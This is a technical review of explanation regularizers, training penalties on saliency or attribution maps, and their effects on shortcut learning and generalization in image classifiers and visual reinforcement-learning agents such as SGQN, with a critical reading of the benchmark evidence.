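# Training agents toward sparse or task-relevant explanations: effects on generalization and on what the policy computes

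## What it means to train an agent on its own explanations

An explanation regularizer is a term added to a neural network's training objective to influence which features the network's explanations highlight. The explanation is usually an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which gives each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, a score intended to measure how much that part mattered to the output. Besides the usual training toward right answers, the regularizer pushes the network toward maps that highlight few pixels, or the pixels a person would call relevant.

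Ross (2018) argues in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that training examples supply only questions and answers, which many different rules fit equally well. A network can therefore be right for the wrong reasons and fail when conditions change. Researchers first trained image classifiers on their explanations and later did the same with agents that act from images, hoping that an agent that responds to the right things will cope better with unfamiliar scenes.

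### Policies, values and pixels

An agent works in steps. At each step it observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward, a number for how well things went. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, assigns a probability to every action in every state. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms also train a value function. Its commonest form is the Q-value $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and keeps to its policy afterwards. Imitation learning does without rewards: a network learns to predict, from recorded states, the action that an expert took.

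When the state is an image, neither rewards nor demonstrations indicate which of its thousands of pixels matter. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a driving example. Network A learns to drive from images of the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B learns from the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the demonstrations, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. The light is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not when conditions change.

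The car example is hypothetical, but De Haan and colleagues found the same effect in the Atari game Pong. They overlaid the previous action on the game's frames as a small symbol. A network trained on these frames predicted unseen expert actions better than one trained on clean frames, but scored worse when it played the game. Testing on held-out demonstrations does not catch this kind of shortcut, because it works in those demonstrations too.

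Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same thing in agents that learn from reward. They define the generalization gap as the average reward in the training environments minus the expected reward over the distribution those environments came from. They call it observational overfitting when an agent overfits to parts of the image that are irrelevant to how the environment works. In their example, an agent played 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, and attribution maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer, which change as the level proceeds. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, against a standard deviation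 of 40 between runs. These gains were only about a tenth, so the scoreboard was only part of the problem. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backward as Sonic runs forward.

A linear model in the same paper shows why reward alone cannot determine which inputs a policy relies on. One part of the observation encodes the underlying state identically in every level, and another part scrambles that state differently in each level. On a single training level, a policy can use the stable part, the scrambled part or any blend of the two, and it will choose the same actions and earn the same reward. Only a policy that ignores the scrambled part still works when the level changes. Song and colleagues prove, for a one-step version, that gradient descent does not remove the weight on the scrambled part. They add that a designer who knows which inputs are scrambled can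 easily solve the problem by penalizing the weights on those inputs. Explanation regularizers are meant to do something similar in deep networks, where no separate set of weights processes the background.

Much larger systems have the same weakness today. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists camera viewpoint, background and lighting among the incidental cues that robot policies may pick up. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) cites studies in which the instruction has little influence when the scene's appearance already determines the robot's action.

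### How to compute an attribution map

For a classifier, the map scores pixels by their effect on a class. For an agent, it scores them by their effect on the policy or on a Q-value. These are the main recipes:

- The input gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for all pixels in one backward pass through the network.
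- Guided backpropagation runs that backward pass but deletes negative signals along the way. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, got sharper pictures from it, though the result is no longer a true gradient.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, follows gradients back only as far as the last convolutional layer and produces a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in some common networks.
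- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accumulates gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. The scores then add up to the difference in output between the two.
- Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how the output moves. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a grey square.

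These methods can disagree about the same network. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gradient gives $x$ no credit, even though returning $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. It is also hard to tell which method is right. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a faulty model from a faulty attribution method, or either of these from artifacts of the test itself.

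A map can mark the right places without showing what the agent does with them. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents that scored well and had sensible-looking maps. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, the agent could not catch the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain that the map misleads viewers because it highlights the ball and both paddles. Viewers assume that the agent tracks everything relevant, but it infers the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. In their view, only changing the game can expose this.

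### Few pixels or the right pixels

Ross considers penalizing explanations that are too complex or that conflict with what experts know. The first penalty is meant to produce a sparse map, with high scores on only a few pixels. The second is meant to produce a map that highlights task-relevant features, which requires a relevance mask marking the parts of each input that matter. People can draw the mask by hand, or researchers can derive it from another source. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) build the mask from eye-tracking records of human players and drivers.

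Papers often pursue sparsity and task relevance together because they assume that irrelevant material is mostly background, which usually covers a large area. But a shortcut may also be small. For example, a driving agent may rely on a dashboard light that covers a few pixels, while the things it should watch are spread across the whole windshield.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) built a deliberately extreme case. They encoded the action a strong expert would most probably choose in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each game frame, and trained agents to predict the expert's choices. Control agents got random values in the same pixels. Both groups reached human-level scores or better, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. Attribution maps did distinguish them, which supports using maps for diagnosis. Rewarding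 sparse maps, however, would have favoured the wrong agents, those trained with real hints, because a map confined to a few hint pixels is about as sparse as a map can be.

### Where a method can act

With an attribution penalty, the training program computes the attribution map and penalizes, for example, high scores outside the relevance mask. Ross penalizes input gradients in this way, and prefers a soft penalty to outright removal because human markings are often imprecise. The argument for this approach is that if explanations describe a model's behaviour faithfully, constraining the explanation should also constrain the behaviour.

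A consistency loss acts on the network's output. The program removes or alters the supposedly irrelevant part of the image, runs the network again and penalizes any change in the answer. This comparison doesn't depend on a gradient being trustworthy, but someone has to choose which part to remove and what to put in its place. In *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) use the agent's own saliency map to choose what to remove. Their loss keeps the highest-scoring pixels, blanks out the rest and penalizes any change in the Q-value. This works only if the early maps are reasonably good, as they acknowledge. If such a loss were applied on its own to a driving agent whose map already peaks on the brake light, it would preserve the light and could blank out the pedestrian.

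An input mask acts earlier still, on what enters the network. For example, *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) uses a filter to hide non-salient regions of the camera image from a large robot model. Masking is the most direct of these interventions, since a policy cannot respond to pixels it never receives. It is also the bluntest, and *When Listening Becomes Easier* objects that permanently discarding an input may remove something another task needs.

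### Reliance

To judge any of these methods one needs a measure of what a policy responds to that does not itself depend on a gradient map. Split each state into a relevant part $u$, the street, and an irrelevant part $v$, the dashboard. The policy's reliance on $v$ is the average change in its choice of action when someone replaces $v$ with another value $v'$ and leaves $u$ alone:

$$R_v(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(u,v),\,v'}\Big[\,D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid u,v),\ \pi(\cdot \mid u,v')\big)\Big].$$

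The average is over states and over replacements picked without regard to $u$. $D$ is a distance between two probability distributions, such as half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. Suppose the street outside stays the same, and the driving agent brakes with probability 0.95 when the light is on and 0.10 when it is off. Then $D$ is 0.85 for that frame, whereas it would be zero for an agent whose action probabilities don't depend on the light.

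*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) expresses the ideal as $P(a \mid u,v) = P(a \mid u)$, meaning that once $u$ is known, $v$ adds nothing to the prediction of the action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues make the stronger demand that the distribution of actions stay the same when someone sets the irrelevant variables to new values. The equation alone doesn't rule out shortcuts. If the light in the recordings is on exactly when the street calls for braking, the equation holds on those recordings even for an agent that responds only to the light. Testing the stronger condition requires creating cases that the recordings lack, such as the light being on when the road is empty.

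A policy with low reliance on $v$ can still drive badly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues point out that a policy which always outputs the same action is perfectly robust in their sense, so one must also check that the policy still responds to $u$. The choice of what replaces $v$ matters too. A grey patch over the dashboard is unusual, and the policy may react to the patch itself. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of attribution methods, mentions realistic filled-in content as a remedy. Greydanus and colleagues instead blur a small region and score it by half the squared distance between the policy's raw outputs before and after. This score approximates reliance on one spot in one frame, so maps made by occlusion or blurring are more directly related to reliance than maps made from gradients at a single point.

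### What can happen to the brake-light agent

Network A brakes when the dashboard light is on. Suppose we train it again with an explanation regularizer that marks the dashboard as irrelevant, and the attribution map is then dark over the dashboard. At least three different things could have happened inside the policy.

The regularizer may have produced the targeted change its designers want, so that switching the light on and off in an otherwise fixed image now affects the probability of braking much less than before.

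The explanation penalty may instead have changed the policy in a general way, so that it perhaps drives better, but no better than if a regularizer had marked a random patch of sky. One known way this can happen is through smaller input gradients. Ross notes that the penalty shrinks all gradients if the mask marks every input as irrelevant, and cites 1992 work by Drucker and Le Cun in which penalizing the size of input gradients improved generalization without a relevance mask.

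The regularizer may instead have caused a display change, in which the map no longer highlights the light but the light still controls the brake. The flat stretch in the example by Sundararajan and colleagues shows how this can happen. If a lamp is always either on or off in the training images, a network can respond to its brightness with a curve that is flat around "off", flat around "on" and steep in between, where there are no training images. The input gradient is then close to zero in every image, so the penalty on it is too, but switching the lamp on or off still changes the action as much as before.

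| Outcome | Map over the light | Braking when only the light changes | Same effect if the regularizer marks sky instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted change | fades | moves less than before | no |
| General change | may fade | may move less | yes |
| Display change | fades | moves as much as before | either way |

These outcomes can also occur together. A penalty might make the whole network less sensitive to small changes in its input, which helps on unfamiliar roads, and lower the explanation map's values over the dashboard without making braking depend any less on the lamp. The agent would then have a better test score and a cleaner map but would still brake because of the lamp. Detecting this requires switching the lamp by hand and training a second agent with the wrong region marked.

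## How the penalties are built in image classifiers

Image classifiers are convenient for testing explanation regularizers because researchers can plant a shortcut in the training images, scramble it in the test images and measure how far accuracy falls. Much of the later work builds on a penalty that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez added to the training of small networks in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017).

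### Penalizing gradients in the irrelevant region

Their classifier takes image $n$ and gives each class $k$ a probability $\hat y_{nk}$. Training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, with $y_{nk}$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The last is an ordinary penalty on large network weights $\theta_i$. The middle term is the explanation regularizer. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked pixel $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the term penalizes input gradients only at marked pixels, and $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant pixels because enlarging them on relevant pixels would require a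 target size, which is unknown. Even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient when the image is far from the network's decision boundary.

Training on this loss requires differentiating twice, because the middle term already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels and the program must differentiate the loss again with respect to each weight. In a network with one pixel and two weights, $f(x) = w_2\max(0, w_1x)$, the input gradient is $w_1w_2$ when $w_1x$ is positive. The penalty is its square, $w_1^2w_2^2$, and the derivative of the penalty with respect to $w_1$ is $2w_1w_2^2$. In a real network, the program backpropagates once to get the map, then again through that whole calculation to find how each weight affects the map.

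If the output were a weighted sum of the pixels, the input gradient would be the weights, and the penalty would amount to the remedy that Song and colleagues suggested for their linear model. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image, and the penalty constrains it only at the training images.

The best-known test uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues put a 4-by-4 grey square in a random corner of every image. In the training images, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so it revealed the answer. In the test images, the shade was random. A network that scored 96% on ordinary test digits scored 99.6% on these training images but only 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. A change in the explanation map alone cannot explain this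 recovery, because the test shades are unrelated to the digits and a network that still relied on them would have kept making mistakes.

The digit experiment has no run with the wrong region marked, so it doesn't show whether the effect depended on which region was penalized. In the same paper's toy dataset, the choice of region did matter. The images are 5 by 5 pixels, and two rules both give the right answer: the four corners match, or three pixels at the top all differ. Ordinary training consistently found the corner rule, but with enough examples in which the corners were marked as irrelevant, the network used the other rule. The choice of region also affected how much data the network needed. Penalizing everything except the corners brought it to 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty, whereas penalizing the corners lowered accuracy on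 small training sets.

$\lambda_1$ is hard to set. Normally one chooses the value that does best on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this method favours having no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. If $\lambda_1$ is far too high, the network does no better than guessing.

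Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, adapted the idea to medical scans, where doctors' outlines of a lesion can serve as the relevance mask. With two classes, healthy (0) and unhealthy (1), their main version is

$$L = L_c + \lambda\,\Big\|\frac{\partial\,|\hat y_1 - \hat y_0|}{\partial x}\cdot(1 - x_{\text{seg}})\Big\|_2 ,$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss and $x_{\text{seg}}$ is 1 inside the lesion and 0 outside. Their reasoning is that a pixel which moves both outputs up or down together does no harm, so the penalty should only count pixels that move them apart.

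The two penalties are closely related. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019), which later tested both on medical images, takes $\hat y_0$ and $\hat y_1$ to be the raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of class 1, the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of $\hat y_1 - \hat y_0$. The earlier penalty therefore acts on the same gradient as the later one, but shrinks to zero on images where the network is undecided ($p = 1/2$).

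Simpson and colleagues trained on only 64 or 128 images and averaged results over 20 random seeds. They report AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random unhealthy scan above a random healthy one. It rose from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 on pancreas scans and from 0.864 to 0.877 on heart scans, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 on brain tumours. Only the liver gain and the brain loss are clearly larger than the spread between seeds, so these results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the method reduces overfitting.

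### Penalizing every gradient

The same penalty without a relevance mask presses on all input gradients at once. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly so that a network misreads them. They minimize

$$H(y,\hat y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x H(y,\hat y)\|_2^2 ,$$

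where $H$ is the classification loss and $\nabla_x H$ its gradient with respect to the pixels. A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the loss by about $\nabla_x H\cdot\delta$. The fast gradient sign method, a simple attack, moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and so gains about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Smaller gradients leave the attacker less to gain, as long as the steps are small.

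On two digit datasets and one letter dataset, networks trained with the gradient penalty did well on adversarial examples made for other networks. Adversarial training, the usual defence, mixes such examples into the training data. It sometimes did slightly better against changes no larger than those used in training, while the gradient penalty generally did better against larger ones. The networks trained with the penalty still seemed vulnerable to examples made using their own gradients. On photographs of house numbers, combining the two defences worked best against most of the attacks. These results show robustness to an early one-step attack and should not be taken as evidence that the networks are secure.

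This result also matters for understanding what explanation regularizers do to a policy. The penalty does not target any particular feature, so any effect it has is a general one. A masked penalty's benefit can therefore be credited to the mask only if the penalty works better with the mask than without it.

### Replacing the gradient with another attribution

A plain gradient can miss a feature that matters, as in the lamp example above. Two groups kept the attribution penalty but changed how the attribution is computed.

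Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used contextual decomposition. For a chosen group of pixels $S$, this method splits the network's raw output into a part $\beta$ that it attributes to the group and a remainder $\gamma$, carrying both forward through the layers. The loss is

$$L = L_c + \lambda \sum_i\sum_S \big\|\beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S}\big\|_1 ,$$

where $x_{i,S}$ is the group $S$ in image $i$ and $e_{i,S}$ is the importance that a person thinks it should have, often zero. Because $\beta$ comes out of a forward pass, ordinary backpropagation suffices.

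The method can also penalize features that aren't confined to one region of an image. In one experiment, each digit had its own colour during training, and the researchers inverted the colours for the test. Marking a region is useless here because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues instead penalized the contribution of individual pixels, since a single pixel can reveal colour but not shape. This raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while accuracy with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues stayed at 0.2%. However, a network that classifies 31% of digits correctly is still using colour a good deal.

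Their more practical test used photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. About half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones do. Penalizing reliance on the patches raised the F1 score, which balances missed cancers against false alarms, from 0.56 to 0.61 on test images without patches. Leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.59, so more than half of the gain was possible without a penalty. The gradient penalty lowered the score to 0.46, but the researchers had to run it with small batches and little tuning because of memory limits.

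In Rieger and colleagues' decoy-digit test, one pass through the data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 17.1 with their own method, contextual decomposition. They also present their method as needing less computation, a saving that appears when one freezes the early layers and retrains only the last few. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, reran the skin-lesion code on the full network and found that contextual decomposition was slower and used more memory than both gradient-based methods.

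Their own attribution, expected gradients, extends integrated gradients. Instead of one neutral baseline it uses other training images:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\Big[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\Big].$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $x'$ is a random training image and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so the program measures the gradient at a random point on the straight line between the two images. In the lamp example, the line from a lamp-on image to a lamp-off image crosses the steep part of the response, so the lamp gets credit. A penalty on expected gradients can therefore have an effect even where the plain gradient is zero. Integrated gradients would do the same but needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per image. Erion and colleagues found that one random $x'$ per image and training step is enough, because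 the errors average out over many steps.

Their sparsity prior uses these scores to push a network toward few features without saying which. Let $\bar\phi_i$ be the average absolute score of feature $i$ over the whole dataset and $p$ the number of features. The penalty is $-2G$, where

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j|}{2p\sum_i \bar\phi_i}$$

is the Gini coefficient that economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when all features matter equally and close to 1 when a single feature has all the importance. Erion and colleagues predicted whether patients would survive ten years from 118 medical features, training on just 100 patients and repeating the experiment 200 times with new samples. The sparsity prior gave more accurate predictions than several standard ways of making networks sparse, and a sparsity penalty on plain gradients did poorly.

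This result comes from tabular data, where a given column always holds the same measurement, so it does not support sparse maps in general. In a video game the important object moves, so no fixed set of pixels is the right one to keep. The sparsity was also measured with the same attribution scores that training optimized, and nobody altered the "unused" features to see whether predictions changed.

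The paper has a better control in another experiment, which predicted how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs. The penalty there encouraged similar scores for genes linked in a network of known biological relationships, and prediction improved. When the researchers replaced this network with a random one, prediction was no better than without a penalty, so the improvement came from the biological knowledge rather than from a general smoothing effect.

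In their image experiments, the researchers divided each attribution map by its standard deviation before penalizing unevenness. They explain that the network could otherwise satisfy the penalty by scaling all its attributions toward zero without changing its predictions. Such scaling doesn't affect the Gini coefficient, which is a ratio, but it would reduce a penalty on the raw size of the gradient. Training for smoother maps lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 93% to 85%, but greatly improved accuracy on very noisy images. When the researchers limited the accuracy loss to one percentage point, the robustness gain was small, and penalizing plain gradients also gave a modest gain.

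### Saliency guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, do without a relevance mask and let the network's own gradients pick the pixels. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel of image $x$ and rank the pixels by it.
2. Take the $k$ pixels with the lowest gradients (half of all pixels in the image experiments) and replace them with random values from the normal colour range. Call the result $\tilde x$.
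3. Run the network on $\tilde x$ as well.
4. Update the weights to reduce

$$L_c + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the network gives the same class probabilities for both images and grows as those probabilities become more different. The program uses the gradient only to rank the pixels, so it never has to differentiate the gradient.

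This is a consistency loss, and it constrains outputs as well as maps. Apart from the choice of distance, the second term is nearly the earlier definition of reliance, with the low-gradient pixels as the irrelevant part $v$. If training drives this term to zero, the network has stopped responding to random changes in those pixels. The term would even detect the lamp with the flat response, because the lamp's gradient is low, so the program randomizes it and the output jumps.

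This method cannot distinguish a shortcut from a relevant feature. The method Bertoin and colleagues developed for agents has the same weakness and the same structure, but uses a Q-value in place of class probabilities.

Ismail and colleagues wanted clearer maps, not better generalization. The maps became sparser, and test accuracy barely changed, going from 99.4% to 99.3% on digits, from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6% to 96.9% on bird photographs. When the researchers blacked out pixels in the digit images, starting with the highest-ranked, accuracy fell much faster after saliency guided training. They take this as a sign of more faithful maps, but it could equally mean that the network now depends on fewer pixels and loses accuracy more easily when they are removed. That would be a drawback for an agent that has to cope with a partly hidden object.

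Training is also slower. On CIFAR-10 it took 124 passes of 75 seconds instead of 118 passes of 24 seconds, and twice the memory.

### Who draws the mask

Masks are easy to make when the experimenter planted the shortcut and knows where it is. In medicine, they can come from outlines that specialists have already drawn, as in GradMask. For the skin photographs, Rieger and colleagues wrote a rule that cuts each image into segments and marks those whose colour differs strongly from what they call typical Caucasian skin. No one had to label images by hand, but the rule would need rewriting for patients with darker skin.

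A mask also covers only the shortcuts that someone has noticed. After removing the patches' influence, Rieger and colleagues found that their networks had learned another shortcut, the rulers in some images. Doctors more often lay a ruler next to a lesion they believe to be cancer, so rulers appear in roughly 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Networks trained with the penalty and those trained without it both used the rulers.

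Some methods reduce the amount of marking people must do. In the toy dataset, Ross and colleagues could change the rule the network learned with 50 marked examples, 0.2% of the data, provided that every training batch included some of them. They also tried a version without human marking, in which they train a network, mark the pixels where its gradients are largest as irrelevant, and train a new network that must rely on other pixels. On the decoy digits, one round was enough to recover normal accuracy. A person must still decide which of the resulting networks is right for good reasons. For ordinary photographs, *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) points to Salient ImageNet, which has masks for 52,521 images. The masks came from people judging regions proposed using the activity of individual neurons.

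### How the methods compare

Independent comparisons are less favorable to these penalties than the original papers. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) confirms the decoy results. On pictures of clothing with a planted shortcut, accuracy was 58.3% with ordinary training, 89.4% with the gradient penalty and 76.7% with contextual decomposition. On skin lesions without patches, however, all three were within half a percentage point of each other, at about 88%.

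Heo and colleagues made the digit test harder by having the decoy fill half of the image and randomly swapping its position with the digit's. They also tested on photographs of diseased leaves, where the background is the shortcut, and on the skin lesions. Their own method instead uses the mask to search, for each training image, for the change to the irrelevant region that most harms the classification, and trains the network to classify the image correctly despite that change. The table gives each method's accuracy, in percent, on the group of test images where it did worst.

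| Training method | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Worst-case changes to the irrelevant region | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst-case changes plus gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The gradient penalty helps in every column, but the gain on skin lesions hides a loss of accuracy on cancers, which fell from 79.6% to 63.2% while accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that contextual decomposition may have scored low partly because it was tested with a different network and, on the digits, a different decoy.

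They also looked at the gradients of the trained digit networks. The typical gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty, against 6.7 with a related method that trains on guaranteed bounds instead of a search. Relative to the gradient on the digit itself, though, the decoy's gradient was 0.26 with the penalty and only 0.05 with the bounds. The penalty had made the whole network less sensitive, much as Erion and colleagues warned an unnormalized penalty could, but the network was still fairly sensitive to the decoy compared with the digit. A map drawn on an absolute scale would not have shown this. Heo and colleagues attribute the problem to excessive smoothing and support this with a theoretical analysis of when such penalties fail.

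Their last test used a pretrained network, ResNet-18, on six classes from Salient ImageNet. The gradient penalty reduced the network's relative sensitivity to noise in the irrelevant regions, but accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3%. Combining the penalty with worst-case changes raised accuracy to 94.6% and reduced that sensitivity further. ResNet-18 was already a small network in 2023, so this is weak evidence of how the penalties would work on the large vision models of 2026.

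## Benchmark results in visual reinforcement and imitation learning

Most evidence for explanation regularizers in agents comes from benchmark scores. Researchers train an agent in one visual setting, then measure how much reward it earns in another. These scores are harder to interpret than the decoy-digit results because they also depend on how well the agent controls its body. A simulated robot that walks well in front of a new background may be ignoring the background, or it may have learned to walk better.

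### Saliency-guided Q-networks

The best-known method is the saliency-guided Q-network (SGQN) of Bertoin and colleagues. It adds two losses to an algorithm that learns Q-values. Bertoin and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside a Q-function. An encoder $f$ turns the image into features, which other parts of the network use to estimate Q-values, choose actions and predict an attribution map.

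During training, the program computes the map of $Q(s,a)$ by guided backpropagation and keeps only the highest-scoring pixels. The resulting mask $M_\rho(s,a)$ is 1 for those pixels and 0 for the rest. With the threshold $\rho$ at 0.95, 5% of the image survives, and in two tasks with small objects the researchers kept only 2%. The first loss is a consistency loss like that of saliency guided training,

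$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M_\rho(s,a),\,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel, so that everything outside the mask turns black. The program adds $\lambda L_C$ to the usual loss for Q-values.

The second loss trains the encoder on an auxiliary task. A function $\tau$ blends the frame with a random photograph, and the network must predict from this altered frame which pixels mattered in the clean one:

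$$L_{SL} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{BCE}\big(\hat M(f(\tau(s)),a),\; M_\rho(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

$\hat M$ is the predicted map, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. To predict the map well, the encoder has to keep track of the important pixels even when a photograph covers the scene. The altered frames are used only for this task, not to train Q-values or actions. Bertoin and colleagues expect the two losses to help each other. The consistency loss should sharpen the maps, which makes them better labels for the auxiliary task, and the better features that result should improve the maps again.

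The method was tested on five simulated control tasks: making a two-legged walker stand, making it walk, balancing a pole on a cart, catching a ball in a cup and spinning an object with a finger. A perfect episode scores about 1,000 points. The agents trained for 500,000 steps in front of a fixed background and were then tested with natural videos in the scene. The easy test replaces only the background with video, and the hard test also replaces the ground and the shadows.

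On the easy version, SGQN averaged 906 points, against 836 for each of the two best earlier methods, SODA and SVEA, which also train on frames blended with photographs. On the hard version, it averaged 748, against 468 for SVEA, 430 for SODA and 125 for plain SAC. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 104 points on the standing task to 513 on finger spinning.

Swapping the background while keeping the robot the same is close to the intervention that defines reliance. If SGQN had changed only the attribution map, its agents would have scored no better than plain SAC agents. Their higher scores show that SGQN also changed the policy, but they don't show whether that change was specific to the background or more general.

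### What the ablation adds

Bertoin and colleagues also trained agents with only one of the two losses. The table gives their average scores and the generalization gap between the training scene and the hard videos.

| Agent | Training scene | Hard video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 126 | 417 |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 362 | 419 |
| SAC with map prediction | 940 | 375 | 565 |
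| SGQN (both) | 938 | 747 | 191 |

Either loss alone roughly tripled the score on the hard videos, but neither narrowed the gap between training and hard-video scores, because the agents became much better at the tasks in general and their training scores rose too. But the consistency loss did increase the share of the training score that agents kept on the hard videos, from 23% for plain SAC to 46% with that loss alone.

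The last two rows are the best evidence for the method. Adding the consistency loss nearly doubled the hard score, from 375 to 747, while the training score stayed practically the same, so better control in the training scene cannot explain the gain. The same pattern appears on a single task, pole balancing, where training scores ranged only from 839 to 863 across the four agents, while hard scores rose from 158 for SAC to 544 for SGQN.

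A second worry is that the auxiliary task may help only because the blended photographs resemble the test videos. This doesn't explain the lead over SODA and SVEA, which used the same photographs, or the gain from the consistency loss alone, since those agents never saw blended frames. Bertoin and colleagues also combined SODA with SVEA and averaged 401 on the hard videos, less than either method alone, so stacking two losses that use altered images is evidently not enough to raise the score.

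Neither the main text nor the appendices report an agent trained with random masks, or with masks over the wrong region. These controls matter because blacking out 95% of a frame is a severe distortion in itself. A network that learns to give the same value to a full frame and to a few scattered remnants of it might become less sensitive to clutter whichever pixels remain. An appendix gives another reason to test random masks. The researchers argue there that the first maps look random because the network's initial weights are random, so masking at first amounts to random subsampling, which does little harm because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. They did not test what happens if the masking stays random.

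That appendix also addresses the danger that an early shortcut reinforces itself. It argues that minimizing the usual loss still requires correct Q-values, and that the consistency loss only selects among value functions that fit the training data about equally well. But an agent that keeps using a shortcut such as the brake light can also fit the training data well, so both losses could be small. The video benchmark hardly tests for this danger, because the training background never changes and so cannot help predict the reward.

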